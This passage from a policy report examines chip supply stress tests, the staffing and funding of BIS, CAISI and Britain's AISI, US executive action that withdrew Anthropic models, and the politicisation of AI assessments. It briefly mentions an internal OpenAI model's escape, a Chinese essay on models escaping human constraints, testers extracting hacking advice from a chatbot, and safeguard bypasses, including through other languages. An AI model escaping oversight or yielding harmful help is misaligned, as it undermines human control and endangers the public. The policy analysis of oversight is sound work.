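The basic model also leaves out stockpiles. If companies in the two-industry example held enough spare chips to cover the gap for three months, the year's loss would fall from $60 billion to $45 billion. The model also assumes that chips go to every industry in proportion. Real suppliers favour their largest customers and governments favour their armed forces, and the example shows how much the allocation can affect the loss.

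For AI policy, the most serious omission is the difference between losing output and losing access to new chips. If Taiwan's factories stopped, AI chips already in data centres would keep working, but the world's compute would almost stop growing. At the current rate of growth, a one-year stoppage would leave the world with less than 40% of the compute it would otherwise have had.

Most of that loss would fall on the United States, which received 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026. China gets far fewer of TSMC's newest chips, and SMIC could keep making processors for Huawei as long as its supplies and memory lasted. A Taiwan crisis could therefore set back the AI build-out more in the United States than in China, even while doing more damage to China's economy. The United States would still start with far more installed compute.

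An input-output model of AI compute, in which data centres buy chips and laboratories rent them, could address this more directly. But it would need reliable figures on who rents which chips, and nobody outside the cloud companies has them.

### From a map to a plan

In a stress test, officials suppose that a plant or a country's exports disappear for, say, six months, then use the supply chain map to work out which factories would stop and when. This tends to shift attention from averages to individual inputs. For example, *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that just over 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers come from China. Officials running a stress test would look within that 5% for the inputs that have no approved substitute.

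Where the mapping shows that stocks would run out before a replacement arrived, the government can pay for a larger stockpile or have the factory approve a second supplier now. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) recommends mineral reserves and second sources that factories have tested in advance. It describes full American self-sufficiency as unrealistic.

Exercises test whether people could carry out such a plan. In a tabletop exercise, officials receive news of an imaginary crisis in stages and decide together what to do. This can reveal that two departments are counting on the same stockpile, or that nobody knows who has the authority to order a chipmaker to serve hospitals first.

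RAND, an American research organisation, held an exercise with officials from the executive branch and Congress on what would happen to chip supplies if China took control of Taiwan, peacefully or by force. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes that there were generally no good responses in either case, because nobody had invested beforehand in making the chips elsewhere. Helping Taiwan to resist could bring long economic turbulence that voters would not tolerate. Replacing the lost production would probably also reduce American and allied output for years.

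An exercise like this shows how one group of officials reasoned about one set of scenarios, so it can't rule out better options. But its conclusion about timing is persuasive. A leading-edge chip factory takes years to build and a crisis might last months, so governments have to make all the useful decisions before the crisis, when the spending is hardest to justify.

A government that plans alone can also miss help available elsewhere. Maremonti's *Stress-Testing EU-Taiwan Semiconductor Supply Chains* finds that Europe is strong in chipmaking equipment and Taiwan in manufacturing, so each needs what the other has. Their industrial cooperation is growing, but they have largely neglected joint planning for a shock.

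## Staff, money and powers to obtain information

Money, staff and legal powers differ widely among BIS, CAISI, the UK's AISI and the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for advanced models.

| Body | Money | Staff | Can it make companies give it information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | About $190 million in fiscal 2024, with a 23% rise for fiscal 2026 | About 430 in April 2026 | Yes, through licences, surveys and subpoenas |
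| CAISI | $10 million a year | 20 to 30 in early 2026 | No |
| UK AISI | £66 million a year (about $88 million) | Over 100 technical staff in mid-2026 | No |
| European AI Office | €46 million to start with | About 125 in 2025 | Yes, under the EU's AI Act |

### BIS's staff and workload

BIS grew for a decade and then shrank. Its funded positions rose from 403 to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and its funding roughly doubled, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). About 60% of the new money came in 2022 and 2023. BIS spent most of that on enforcing controls against Russia and on a new office that protects the supply chain for communications technology, so only part of the growth went to chips.

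The auditors also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needs or what skills they should have. It last planned staffing for the whole bureau in 2016, six years before the first broad chip controls. The Commerce Department agreed that BIS should write a plan, but told GAO in December 2025 that it would not respond further.

BIS has lost 101 employees, or 19% of its staff, since 2024. It now has about 430 people, not many more than it had funding for in 2013. The figure for staff losses comes from the government's personnel office and appears in *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026 reprinted by TTNews.

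Many of those who left were hard to replace. Nearly a fifth of the 218 people in the Export Administration, the part of BIS that writes rules and handles licences, have left, including at least 15 licensing officers and the director in charge of chip licences. Ten of the unit's 12 most senior posts have changed hands since the start of 2025. A person familiar with the bureau told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

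Licensing has slowed too, though the published figures measure different things. BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, put the 2025 average at 62 days in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The chip industry's figure of 76 days covers only chip licences for allied countries in the first half of 2025, when BIS reportedly suspended all licensing for a time.

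BIS also processed about a fifth fewer applications in fiscal 2025 than in fiscal 2023, about 30,500 compared with nearly 38,000. If each application took 38 days in 2023 and 62 days in 2025, the number waiting at any moment would have grown by almost a third, from about 4,000 to about 5,200.

Staff losses are only one possible cause. Bloomberg's source blamed a 15% fall in applications and a 43-day government shutdown. Fewer applications would explain lower output but not longer waits. The shutdown cannot explain the count of 30,500, because it began on 1 October 2025, the day after that fiscal year ended.

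Another possible cause is centralised approval. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, insists on being able to review and veto nearly every licence. BIS handles more than a hundred a day, so five minutes on each would take him over eight hours. Hiring more licensing officers would not shorten the queue for his review. The White House defends the approach as an end to rubber-stamping, and a Bloomberg source denied that it had caused a backlog. The delay might be worthwhile if slower reviews caught more diversion, but BIS has published no figures on whether they do.

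Most of the 23% budget rise is for hundreds of new enforcement jobs. More enforcement officers could carry out the random inspections that would show how common smuggling is, but they would not make up for the shortage of people who write rules. That shortage may be one reason the Treasury and the National Security Council took charge of the November 2026 rule on rented chips, although the White House may simply have wanted to control the policy.

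### How CAISI and AISI are funded

CAISI, now called CAISSI, gets about an eighth as much money as its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). For fiscal 2026, part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund brought its budget to about $15 million.

AISI can plan further ahead than CAISI, whose funding depends on what Congress decides each year. The British government's 2025 Spending Review, which sets budgets for several years at a time, gave AISI £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million without specifying the period it covers.

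In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law and authorise $20 million a year for it through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The bill's sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the amount insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed.

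### Hiring specialists and keeping them

Federal pay rules leave American agencies little room to compete for staff. According to the America First Policy Institute, an agency can add a bonus of 25% of salary, or 50% with permission from the government's personnel office, but salary and bonuses together cannot normally exceed $250,600. For someone at the ordinary salary limit of $195,200, a 25% bonus brings the total to $244,000, so the larger bonus can add only another $6,600. The personnel office can lift the limit for posts it considers critical.

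AISI pays its researchers up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That is almost exactly the American salary limit, so higher pay does not explain why AISI has several times as many technical staff. The salary may still be more attractive in London, where AI companies generally pay less than in San Francisco.

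AISI reached that figure by paying an allowance on top of the civil service pay scale. The top package in Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, an AISI job advertisement, is a base salary of £68,770 plus a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reports that AISI also had wide exemptions from normal hiring rules and assembled a team of leading researchers within three months of its founding.

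Nationality rules may limit hiring as much as pay does. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. US federal agencies can generally hire only citizens, and the America First Policy Institute says most staff at American AI developers are foreign nationals. CAISI may therefore be unable to hire many of the people who know most about frontier models.

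When a government hires widely, recruits who are new to the country cannot see classified information for some time. British security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the country, and the highest level usually requires ten. AISI deals with this partly by requiring clearance only for some jobs. A researcher newly arrived from California can test a commercial model but may not be able to read intelligence reports about Chinese models.

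Fixed terms make it easier to recruit people who don't want to leave industry for good. An early advertisement from the AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called, offered terms of 12 to 24 months, including loans and secondments from other employers. But if everyone stayed for two years, half the staff would leave each year, and a recruit who spent the first six months waiting for a security clearance would have only 18 months to use it. Short terms work best alongside permanent staff who remember how last year's tests went.

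American agencies can also borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, and can employ outside experts for up to 130 days a year while letting them keep their company jobs. The America First Policy Institute wants a "Tech Force Reserve" on this model, starting at the Pentagon. It also proposes letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal rules on pay and recruitment.

Part-time experts bring current knowledge but also conflicts of interest. Someone who still works for OpenAI should not test an unreleased Anthropic model or advise on whether to delay it. Officials can usually avoid a conflict by staying out of decisions about a former employer, but AI has so few leading companies that an evaluator who cannot assess Anthropic or OpenAI is of limited use.

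The alternative is to sell the shares, which can cost far more than the cut in salary. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a prospective $900 billion in May 2026. A $100,000 stake would have grown to about $22 million, or somewhat less because the company issued new shares. Hogarth could afford to sell, but a young researcher whose savings are mostly company shares may not feel able to.

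### What $84 million would buy

The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants CAISI to have 184 staff and $84 million a year. The proposal is based on an earlier IFP study, which estimates that each employee would cost about $350,000, including $195,200 in salary, and adds other costs as percentages.

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| 184 staff at $350,000 each | $64.4 million |
| Other overheads, at 10% of staff costs | $6.4 million |
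| Contracts and grants, at 10% of the two items above | $7.1 million |
| Compute, at 8% of the same base | $5.7 million |
| Total | $83.6 million |

IFP would allot the most, $24.6 million, to developing tests and standards. Running the tests and following foreign AI would take $13.7 million. Another $10.2 million would go to sharing the results, working with industry and representing the United States in international standards bodies.

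The $5.7 million compute budget would let CAISI examine many models closely but not train a competitive one. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 a run, it would pay for about 34,000 attempts at the hardest cyber range at the AI Security Institute (AISI). At 2024 prices, it would buy only about 200 H100 chips, while OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million at the end of 2025. AISI says it has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities.

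IFP also describes a smaller CAISI that would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models, but would have little capacity to advise intelligence agencies on what to collect. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, about what this version would cost. The request predates Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking ability alarmed officials in April 2026.

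The America First Policy Institute gives a range of $50 million to $100 million but no similar breakdown. At IFP's cost per person, that would pay for roughly 110 to 220 staff.

Hiring is the main doubt about both proposals. CAISI would have to grow at least sixfold to reach 184 people, and IFP's budget assumes salaries at the pay limit, which already makes hiring hard. AISI, with looser rules and more money, took about two and a half years to pass 100 technical staff. If Congress provided the full $84 million next year, CAISI would probably leave much of it unspent or hire people who were not good enough. A budget that rose over three or four years would be easier to use well.

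IFP supports its case by calculating that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that Britain devotes to AISI. The comparison is weak because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. A better argument is that CAISI's current staff cannot do all the jobs the AI Action Plan gave it, which range from testing Chinese models to helping write security standards for data centres.

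More money would not by itself give CAISI access to anything a company wanted to keep private.

### Ways to obtain information

#### Voluntary agreements

AISI and CAISI both depend on agreements that companies are free to end. AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models and has agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT (2026), the British department that housed AISI until the new government broke up the department. These agreements let testers use the models themselves, often before release. AISI's testers recently got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. They share such findings with the companies so the companies can fix the problems.

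Under the agreements, AISI learns much less about how companies build their models. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers receive no information on how the leading models are trained, although AISI says it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches". Both may be true if companies explain their safety methods but not their training methods.

Companies also choose which governments get access to their models. AISI was the only government body outside the United States that could test Mythos Preview, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American power grids and hospitals, still had no access weeks later.

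A voluntary promise is even weaker if nobody checks whether it is kept. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact. His administration has not said how it will monitor them.

#### Reporting laws

Reporting laws bind even companies that would rather not cooperate. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require developers to publish their plans for managing risk and to report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, which may reveal facts that a company has omitted.

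Under a law signed in July 2026, Illinois will require large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. An auditor can compare a company's published plan with what its staff do. The quality of the audits will depend on the auditors' skill, and few people outside the companies have the skill needed.

The California and New York laws don't cover incidents such as the escape of OpenAI's internal model, and they don't specifically require companies to report how far they have automated their own research. Companies' reports go to state offices, so CAISI may not see them unless a state passes them on.

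The Institute for Progress notes that two pending bills in Congress would fill some of these gaps. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model showed, without prompting, that it could greatly speed up AI research.

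The EU's AI Act gives officials more power than any of the American state laws does. Developers of the most capable models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, run its own tests on a model and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the Act covers models that companies put on the European market, so a model used only for a company's own research in California probably falls outside it. Such models may be the most capable.

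#### Licence conditions and subpoenas

A company that wants an export licence has a strong reason to answer BIS's questions, and BIS can require later reports as a condition of approval. But BIS learns nothing from the licensing process about sales that need no licence, and little about what a Chinese laboratory does with the computing power.

Agencies can also fail to share the information they have. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State help BIS review licence applications, but GAO found that BIS did not give them ready access to all the relevant records, which are spread across several classified and unclassified systems. Officials in those departments also told GAO that BIS had sometimes removed agreed licence conditions without consulting them. BIS replied that the conditions it removed were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. Even if BIS was right, reviewers need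 to know which conditions apply, because they may approve a sale they would otherwise consider too risky if they believe the buyer must report on its customers.

A subpoena is an order to hand over particular records or give testimony. It can cover emails and sales ledgers that nobody wrote for officials to read, so a company has more difficulty presenting only the flattering facts. But investigators have to suspect something before they know what to ask for. Megaspeed had already acquired billions of dollars' worth of hardware by the time the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. Companies can also contest a subpoena, and the delay makes it a poor way to learn about a model due out next week.

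### What smaller states can share, buy or borrow

Australia's AI safety institute will receive A$30 million over four years, about a sixteenth of AISI's funding. At IFP's cost per person, that would pay for about 11 people. Kate Chaney, an Australian member of parliament, argues in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Pearls and Irritations) that AISI could test Mythos Preview when Australia could not because AISI has a larger budget. Money is probably part of the reason, since a company gains little from giving a model to people who cannot test it well. But Britain also started earlier and has close ties to the companies, so Australia might not get the same access just by spending more.

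A small institute can save a lot of money by sharing tests. Suppose a good set of cyber tests costs $10 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Ten countries would spend $110 million in the first year if each built and ran its own set, but $20 million if they built one set together and each ran it. AISI already gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so a new institute does not have to write its own.

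Countries can also divide up the testing. AISI and CAISI did this with Kimi K3, and in 2025 a group of national institutes, led by Singapore's, tested models in ten languages. Joint multilingual tests suit small countries well, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Malay, and a local institute can easily find speakers to check. The most sensitive tests are harder to share, because each additional partner makes the questions more likely to leak, and a government may not want allies to know which weaknesses in its networks worry it.

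A government can hire a private evaluator to do assessments it cannot do itself. It still needs a few experts of its own to choose the evaluator and question the results, especially when two evaluators mean different things by a "hardened" target. It can also borrow staff through secondments, or computing time from a larger ally. Borrowed help is least reliable in a crisis, when the ally will want its experts back.

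#### The European Union

The EU is much richer than Australia but has some of the same problems. Negele and colleagues find that the European AI Office has attracted prominent researchers and has legal powers that no similar body has. But its pay scales and hiring rules are less flexible than AISI's, and its team is too small to keep the EU's institutions informed about frontier AI, let alone 27 national governments. The office's starting budget of €46 million was less than half of AISI's initial £100 million.

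The office also has no mandate to work on defence or national security, which remain the responsibility of member states. It could force a company to explain what its model can do in a cyberattack, but it could not plan a military response. France's institute, INESIA, has a national security mandate but no comparable power over companies. It is a consortium of existing bodies, and critics quoted in the study think it lacks a stable budget and may suffer from rivalry between its members.

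Germany had no AI safety institute when the study appeared in December 2025. It had AI specialists scattered across the chancellery, several ministries and its information security agency, while many of the best-qualified German researchers worked in Silicon Valley or for other countries' institutes. Negele and colleagues argue that Europe lacks political will more than it lacks talent. That seems too optimistic, given their own finding that little of the world's top AI talent works in Europe. A government that wanted to bring German researchers home would need to offer them terms similar to AISI's.

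Germany could still gain something by joining the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, where governments share information about testing. The EU took part in the network, but Germany did not do so in its own right. Joining would require a handful of competent officials, far fewer than a full institute needs.

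## Where the experts sit and whom they answer to

A larger budget would let CAISI test more models, but the test results can improve decisions only if they reach decision-makers unaltered. Whether they do depends largely on where the experts sit in government.

Governments house these experts in three main ways. A civilian technical institute, such as CAISI or Britain's AISI, belongs to an ordinary ministry and can publish its work. An intelligence-led body, such as a testing programme under the NSA, works mostly in secret. A unit at the centre of government works directly for the president or prime minister. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

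| Test | Civilian institute | Intelligence-led body | Unit at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to secrets | Limited without help from other agencies | Best | Good, if agencies share |
| Trust of companies | Good while it cannot punish them | Mixed | Mixed, since companies also lobby it |
| Speed | Quick to test, slow to reach leaders | Quick to test and warn | Quickest to decide |
| Independence from policy | Fair, but leaders can easily bypass it | Fair, though the agency has its own uses for what it finds | Poor |
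| Public accountability | Best, if it publishes | Poor, mostly through closed committees | Depends on whether its head testifies |

Lack of access to secret information is the easiest problem to fix. A taskforce called TRAINS already lets CAISI work with experts from the NSA, the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

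Trust is harder to repair. A company shows its weaknesses most readily to people who cannot punish it for them. CAISI cannot punish anyone, but it belongs to the same department as BIS, which can. The NSA is good at keeping companies' secrets, but a company may reasonably suspect that the agency would keep some of the flaws it finds secret to use in its own hacking.

### CAISI's directors and its public reports

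In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, but he lasted four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House stepped in, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. Earlier in the year the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The department itself said it had decided to go in another direction, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*.

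Burns's career would have been a fair reason to keep him out of decisions about Anthropic's models, but not to remove him altogether if the real cause was the Pentagon's quarrel with his former employer.

His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Commerce Department gave CyberScoop no explanation and put Arvind Raman, director of CAISI's parent body NIST, temporarily in charge of the centre. It still had no permanent director in November.

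CAISI was also losing control over what it told the public. On 5 May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Within days the announcement was gone from NIST's website. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that CAISI's staff were ordered to take the page down but never learned why. At the time, Commerce officials, national security officials and pro-industry aides were fighting over who would control AI policy.

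In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government implemented a new executive order. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. CAISI continued to test models internally.

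The halt was incomplete at first, and CAISI published its findings on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, in July. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to the commerce secretary that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing results on Chinese censorship and propaganda, which it was supposed to study under Trump's AI Action Plan. By November, ABC News was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

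Republicans objected too. Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina supported a larger role for the NSA, but he asked the White House to let CAISI publish wherever possible, because companies and researchers build on its work (Budd 2026).

### The June executive order

President Trump signed the order on 2 June. It requires the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a secret benchmark for models' hacking ability and to design the voluntary scheme for giving officials early access to models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

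The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has a minor part. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the three agencies consult the commerce secretary, through NIST, on the scheme as a whole. It does not list Commerce among the bodies the NSA director consults when designating a model. According to Gizmodo, people familiar with the matter told the *Journal* that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

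There is a good case for the NSA's role, because hacking was the most urgent danger and no other federal body understands it as well. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark able to show when a model has become dangerous is a better basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order was. But this benchmark covers only hacking. The ability to help someone design a biological virus would not qualify a model for review, so the government still needs CAISI or another body to test for other dangers.

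The NSA may also do more of the work than the order suggests. The Brennan Center notes that CISA has lost a third of its staff and has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump returned to office.

The administration reportedly finished the scheme in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the scheme covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to AISI, which often tests American models before their release.

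### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a private letter. Anthropic would now need an export licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

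Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company had warned officials about a way to bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking capabilities.

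On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government asked it to. The administration approved a general launch on 8 July.

Before this order, according to Mayer Brown, the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. Under three BIS advisory opinions, using software remotely does not count as an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada is suing to overturn the order.

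Critics from different political camps concluded that the scheme was no longer voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto preapproval regime. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could secretly give a friendly party or company early access to a model and deny it to a rival. The paper offers no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that another administration might also have legitimately acted against Mythos.

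Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the critics some support when he testified to Congress in July. He said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the executive order.

At the G7 summit in June, French President Macron warned that if the United States could switch AI models off overnight, that would hurt both the economies that rely on them and the companies that sell them, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

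#### Who assessed the risk

Kessler told Congress the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and denied that a phone call had prompted it. When asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he said that another part of the department, CAISI, was responsible for assessing models. According to S&P Global, he also said the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed the order because private letters of this kind do not need their approval.

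Transformer describes a smaller role for CAISI. It reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic withdrew it, but that the results had little influence. The outcome depended more on a contest among people with access to the president, including chief of staff Susie Wiles, treasury secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders.

Both accounts could be true, since Lutnick may have had CAISI's results and acted for other reasons. A dated copy of the assessment would show what CAISI had concluded before he sent the letter, but none is public.

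If Kessler's account is right, a company that let CAISI test its model may have supplied the grounds for shutting the model down. Other companies would then have a reason to show CAISI as little as they can, although refusing a test altogether may now look even riskier than allowing one.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants Congress to set the procedure in law, with clear rules based on technical facts.

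### The move towards the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the testing centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited the two men to help run the centre about six months earlier, according to CNA. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. In November ABC News reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

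The argument about coordination has some force, because in June the people who had tested Mythos were not the ones deciding what to do about it. Supporters also hope a place near the president will bring the centre more money. Critics fear the White House will alter or mute findings that the technology industry dislikes. Congress can at least question Kratsios and Cairncross, whose posts require Senate confirmation, but it has much more trouble getting testimony from a president's personal aides.

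Trump had also created a new central body, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal work on AI. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The force reports to Trump and Wiles.

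Clayton, a lawyer and former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, became director of national intelligence in August. His appointment brings secret information about foreign AI closer to the people making policy. But his two jobs conflict, because as intelligence chief he has to tell the president how far ahead the United States is, whatever the answer, while as head of the force he has to keep it ahead.

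In September, before his appointment, he also rejected calls for a pause in AI development, arguing that other countries would carry on, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. An analyst who found that China had fallen far behind, and that a pause would therefore do little harm, would contradict the boss's public position.

Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the force has 120 days to produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. The deadline is therefore about 1 February 2027, and no report had appeared by early December. The force has begun to oversee the voluntary safety accord that AI companies signed in September. On 3 December its members met six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI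 accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They will also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January.

### Britain's institute and Cabinet committee

Britain has kept its testers inside a ministry but given them close links to the intelligence agencies and the prime minister. Transformer reports that Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, became AISI's interim director in September 2025. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

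This arrangement seems to have worked well with companies. In the documents published with GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) and with Mythos and Fable (Anthropic), the companies credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. AISI has far more money and staff, so its position in government can explain only part of the difference.

On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister's Office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Andy Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, a group of ministers who take decisions for the whole government. The committee does no testing, so it will depend on AISI and the intelligence agencies for its facts. It is too new to have a record, but it should help when a problem crosses departments, for example if AISI finds that a model can break into hospital networks and the health minister has to pay for the repairs.

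Politics could distort British assessments in the opposite direction from American ones. Burnham wants other countries to sign a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI, and alarming results from AISI would help him persuade them. Leung's two jobs make it easier for her to bring bad news to the prime minister, but they also involve her in policy that her institute's findings may support or undermine.

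No law specifically protects AISI, so a later government could close or move it as easily as this one could expand it. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, from Business Quarter, reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill.

### China's several authorities

China divides the work differently. The economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The commerce ministry handles export controls. The Cyberspace Administration, both a government regulator and a Communist Party office, makes companies register chatbots and similar services before offering them to the public.

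In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which concern models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. Lutnick took the opposite view of remote access in his June letter. In the draft, the ministry exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* reports that until the list is final, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

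To apply such a rule, somebody in Beijing has to judge whether a particular model contains a restricted technology. Outsiders do not know who does this, what tests they run, or whether the security services can overrule them. The ministry says that one aim is to prevent misuse and that most AI technology will remain free to export, but outsiders cannot examine its reasons for choosing these 23 technologies.

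The party also shapes what officials can say about the dangers of AI. In November its theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* reported that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

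The essay is good evidence that the party now permits this worry in public, but much weaker evidence of what China's leaders believe or what their own experts have found. The party might have published the warning to prepare officials for stricter rules at home, to encourage other countries to slow down, or because its editors think the danger is real. Foreign analysts cannot see the secret assessments that would help them choose between these explanations.

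On the five tests, Chinese leaders probably have good access to companies' secrets, because companies can hardly refuse them. Independence and public accountability look weak. Speed is hard to judge from outside, because a decision that appears quickly may have followed months of argument between ministries.

### What counts as politicisation

An assessment is politicised when someone changes what it says, who can read it or whether it exists because of how its conclusion would affect a policy, a party or a leader's friends. A useful test is whether the official would have done the same if the conclusion had been the opposite.

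Suppressing a report politicises it if the decision depends on what the report concludes. An official who releases only the reassuring reports on hacking has politicised them, while one who withholds every report may be too secretive but has not let their conclusions affect the decision. Withholding the NIST report on weaknesses in AI safeguards would count as politicisation if, as reported, it was done to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

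CAISI's case is less clear. The risk of helping hackers could justify withholding its findings on cyberattacks, but it does not explain why CAISI stopped publishing findings on Chinese censorship. CAISI may have dropped the censorship tests to save staff time, or officials may have wanted to avoid irritating Beijing during trade talks, but nobody has shown which explanation is right.

Rewording is worse than suppression for the people who rely on an assessment, because they don't know that anything is missing. Editors routinely change reports, so the warning sign is a change in confidence without new evidence, as when "could possibly" becomes "will probably".

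The US estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons shows how an assessment can mislead the public without anyone ordering a false conclusion. The secret version recorded doubts and disagreements between agencies, many of which the public version left out. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that these omissions had misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public, but it found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change them.

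Nobody can alter an assessment that was never requested, but the decision not to ask is still political if officials avoided the question because they expected an unwelcome answer. Kessler's explanation for the missing review in June would pass this test if BIS does treat all its private letters the same way. The procedure might still be bad, since the other departments could have spotted a mistake before millions of people lost access to a model.

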